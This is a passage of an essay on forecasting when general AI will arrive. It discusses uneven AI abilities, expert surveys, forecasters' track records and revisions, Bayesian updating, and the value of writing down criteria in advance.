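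Moravec's observation is a useful warning against judging a task's difficulty by how it feels. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed, had it in mind when he gave a 40% chance that by 2030 AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave about 20%. But the observation is a poor guide to the order in which AI overcomes obstacles. Face and speech recognition are old human skills, yet machines became good at both years before they could prove new theorems.

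How easily a computer can check the work is a better predictor for recent models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are especially easy to check as on METR's usual tasks. The author had expected a factor of only four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's. The same models' horizons are therefore 40 to 60 times as long on the especially easy-to-check tasks as on the companies' tasks.

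The supply of examples also matters. The web contains millions of programs, many with tests and a record of how someone fixed them, but very few complete records of how a shop manager dealt with the same three employees for a year.

Investment then widens the gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A company with a product like that has good reason to keep investing in programming, even if another ability is further behind. So an ability can lag for years because nobody has tried very hard to improve it, in which case the lag is weak evidence of a deep obstacle.

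### Inferring one ability from another

We often judge people's abilities from small samples. If someone can prove research-level theorems, we expect that they can also plan a wedding, because nearly everyone who can prove such theorems has also had to organise ordinary life. But an AI model may have had thousands of times as much practice at one of these tasks as at the other.

This is compatible with the finding that models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Suppose three successive models score 20%, 50% and 90% on theorems and 5%, 10% and 15% on planning weddings. The two sets of scores are almost perfectly correlated, and the theorem scores correctly predict which model plans weddings best. But anyone who assumed that 90% on theorems meant human-level planning would be badly wrong, because the relationship between the two scores in humans doesn't hold for these models.

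Even a single skill can be less reliable than it looks. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program much stronger than any human professional. He slowly surrounded a group of stones while playing decoy moves elsewhere on the board, a tactic that another program had found and that a human champion would have noticed.

The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, as saying that people had named it in advance as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky inferred only that the methods behind the proof will extend to anything that can definitely be tested, including making better AI. A system could therefore improve AI very quickly and still be bad at tasks that are harder to test, such as planning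 a wedding. Such a system would be dangerous in his view, but it wouldn't yet be general AI.

OpenAI's Brockman told an interviewer earlier in 2026 that he was "70 to 80%" of the way to considering AGI achieved, R&D World reports. He expected AI's abilities to remain uneven, but to be good enough within a couple of years for almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Another record on tasks AI already does well would do little to support that forecast, which depends on how well AI does the tasks it is worst at.

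### Surveys of experts

In March 2025, AAAI, a scientific society for AI, published the most quoted survey of sceptical opinion. According to Voss, it surveyed 475 researchers, and 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Since the survey came out, the time horizons of the best public models have grown about thirtyfold, and AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

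None of this shows that the 76% were wrong. They were answering a question about current approaches, and companies have since changed their methods as well as their scale. We also don't know whether respondents counted reinforcement learning for reasoning, then about six months old in public products, as a current approach. A researcher could have given the sceptical answer and still expected everything that has happened since. The survey is good evidence that most AI researchers thought something was missing, but it doesn't show what they thought it was or how long they expected it to stay missing.

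In a larger survey in October 2023, Grace, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey one year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

The wording of the question matters even more than the year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the same survey's forecast for full automation of labour was 2116. That is 69 years later than its forecast for machines that beat people at every task, though such machines could presumably do every job. Slow adoption could explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

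The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids some of these problems by asking the same people repeatedly and defining its terms. In spring 2026, it defined AGI as a system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast date is 2050. That date leaves out the 20% chance that they don't agree this century, and including it moves the 50% point to the late 2050s. Journalists could easily overlook this and write that "experts expect AGI by 2050".

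The panel's organisers have made a similar mistake. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) noticed that the report presented the answers to one question as probabilities, although the question had asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario. You may be sure that 23% of the panel will pick the "rapid progress" scenario and still consider that scenario very unlikely. The organisers corrected the wording.

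Experts also disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows.

### Forecasts scored against results

Forecasts become more useful once we can check them against what happened. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on all four AI measures that the organisers highlight. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. The same forecasters greatly overestimated progress on clean hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so their errors on AI didn't come from underestimating technology in general.

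By 2025, forecasts of AI benchmarks had improved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's predictions for the end of that year.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
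| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The errors now went in both directions. Forecasters overestimated only one benchmark score, predicting 88% on SWE-bench Verified. That may not have been a mistake about AI, because the benchmark's faulty problems probably made 88% impossible to reach honestly.

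These people weren't a random sample. Half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. That half did no better on the questions than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy also had almost no connection with beliefs about long-run risk. So we can't identify the right view of general AI by checking who best predicted last year's benchmarks, because two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about whether high scores bring general AI closer.

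In 2022, individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that simply continued the existing trend. But the formula doesn't show what the trend means, and it would not account for an obstacle that had not yet slowed progress.

Company insiders also have a mixed record. Mayland recalls that Hassabis said at the beginning of 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. About 20 months later, OpenAI released a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Outsiders expected a solution much later. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) still had a median of December 2035 in mid-2026, though only 17 people had answered and the question requires AI to work independently. But Douglas, also an insider, did badly with his forecast about continual learning.

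### Two forecasters who kept changing their dates

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has published an unusually complete record of its members' opinions. It is best known for Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Most of the dates come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row is calculated from the group's statement that its dates were about a year and a half earlier than before.

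| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030. Several newspapers reported a larger change in January 2026, from 2027 into the 2030s, and Voss repeats that he moved his median from 2027 to 2034. The year 2027 had been his most likely single year (the mode), which is usually earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. For example, if someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to each of 2028 and 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% over later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029.

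Some of the changes came from new data and others from new judgements. In spring 2026, both men shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate programming, from three years to one year at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement required this large reduction in the assumed size of the obstacle.

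In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had barely changed. Then METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that even under their most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November had been less than 4%. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

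Others were surprised too. Zvi says that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either. He argues that people who changed their minds had been mistaken earlier, since the companies had been saying all along that they were speeding up.

### What to learn from being surprised

When something happens that was very unlikely according to a model, the model may be wrong. Suppose Kokotajlo had been 80% confident in his model, which gave METR's result a 4% chance, and had thought that the result would have a 30% chance if the model was badly wrong. After seeing the result, he should be about 65% confident that the model was badly wrong. He would then need a new model, and he would need to forecast a wider range of dates until he had tested one.

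The pattern of a forecaster's errors determines whether they should move their ranges earlier as well as widen them. Suppose the ranges are meant to contain the truth half the time, but eight out of ten results fall outside them. If four came sooner than the range and four came later, the forecaster should widen the ranges but keep them centred on the same dates. If all eight came sooner, the forecaster should also shift the ranges earlier. AI benchmarks looked like the second case in 2022. By 2025 many forecasters had made the correction, and results came both sooner and later than forecast.

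Lifland's record shows the same thing. Between 2021 and April 2025 he changed his date five times, always to an earlier one. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone in the same direction only one time in 16, so he had probably been too slow to react. But anyone who assumed in April 2025 that the pattern would continue would have been wrong about the rest of that year, when he moved his date later, to 2033 and then 2035. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now, after which the next surprise could go either way.

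In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks many of the November revisions were in the right direction but worries that some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made a more modest change after November's scientific results, from a 50% to a 65% probability of AGI by 2028. By Bayes' rule, he treated the month's news as a little less than twice as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. That seems reasonable for evidence drawn mostly from mathematics and physics.

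Surprisingly fast progress may be evidence about some obstacles but not others. METR's estimate covered well-specified tasks, so it isn't new evidence that anyone has solved continual learning.

### Moving goalposts

People who still see obstacles to general AI after so many have been overcome are often accused of moving the goalposts. The usual example is chess, which many people regarded as a test of intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and as a matter of fast calculation afterwards.

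A defender can reply that chess turned out to be a poor proxy for broad intelligence. People had assumed that a machine would need broad intelligence to play well, because humans seem to, but Deep Blue played well without it and couldn't do anything else. This is a discovery about chess, and ignoring it would be strange. The Riemann hypothesis may also turn out to be a poor proxy. The real proof needed much less hardware than in the scenario Understanding AI recalls from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware.

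The reply is good only if the defender can point to a system that passes the test but lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. Deep Blue is clearly such a system. A sceptic who dismisses ARC-AGI-3 should likewise name an ability that learning an unfamiliar game was supposed to show, and find a model that does well on the games but lacks that ability.

People can also lower the standard for AGI. Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2026 that AI had already achieved AGI, but his standard was an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%. By most definitions, a general AI should be able to learn to build and run a company. Marcus, whom Forrester accuses of raising the standard, accuses people who announce AGI of lowering it. Both complaints can be fair, and writing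 down a definition beforehand would make either change easy to see.

### Writing the criteria down first

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to record predictions about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion so they could later compare their predictions with the results.

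Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without defining it precisely. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the prediction in a form that could turn out false, describes what would have to happen along the way, and gives that version a probability of about 6%. Intermediate steps let people see a forecast going wrong before its final date and make it harder to explain away a failure afterwards.

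Good criteria are hard to write. The trigger about software projects doesn't specify the kind of project. Twenty times a 12-hour horizon is 240 hours, or six working weeks, so models may already have reached that length on software that is very easy to check while remaining far from it on ordinary work. A criterion can also measure something unrelated to AI progress. Mayland gave only a 2% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, mainly because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution.

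Douglas's prediction sets no criterion, so each reader must decide in December whether notes, long contexts or Google's sleep method count as "solved in a satisfying way". A sharper version might be that by the end of 2027, a model will do a varied office job for three months and, in the third month, make fewer than half as many mistakes as a fresh copy with the original instructions. The model should also keep the skills it had at the start, and the company must not have trained it on that job.

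Both sides would then write down how likely such a result is if continual learning is solved and if it isn't. Suppose they agree on 70% and 10%, since a good solution might still fail in a badly run office and a clever set of notes might succeed without much real learning. Someone who starts with a 30% probability that continual learning is solved should move to 75% after a pass and to about 13% after a failure. If the two sides later discover that the job was too easy, they can change the test, but they keep the old numbers on record beside the new ones, along with the reason for the change.
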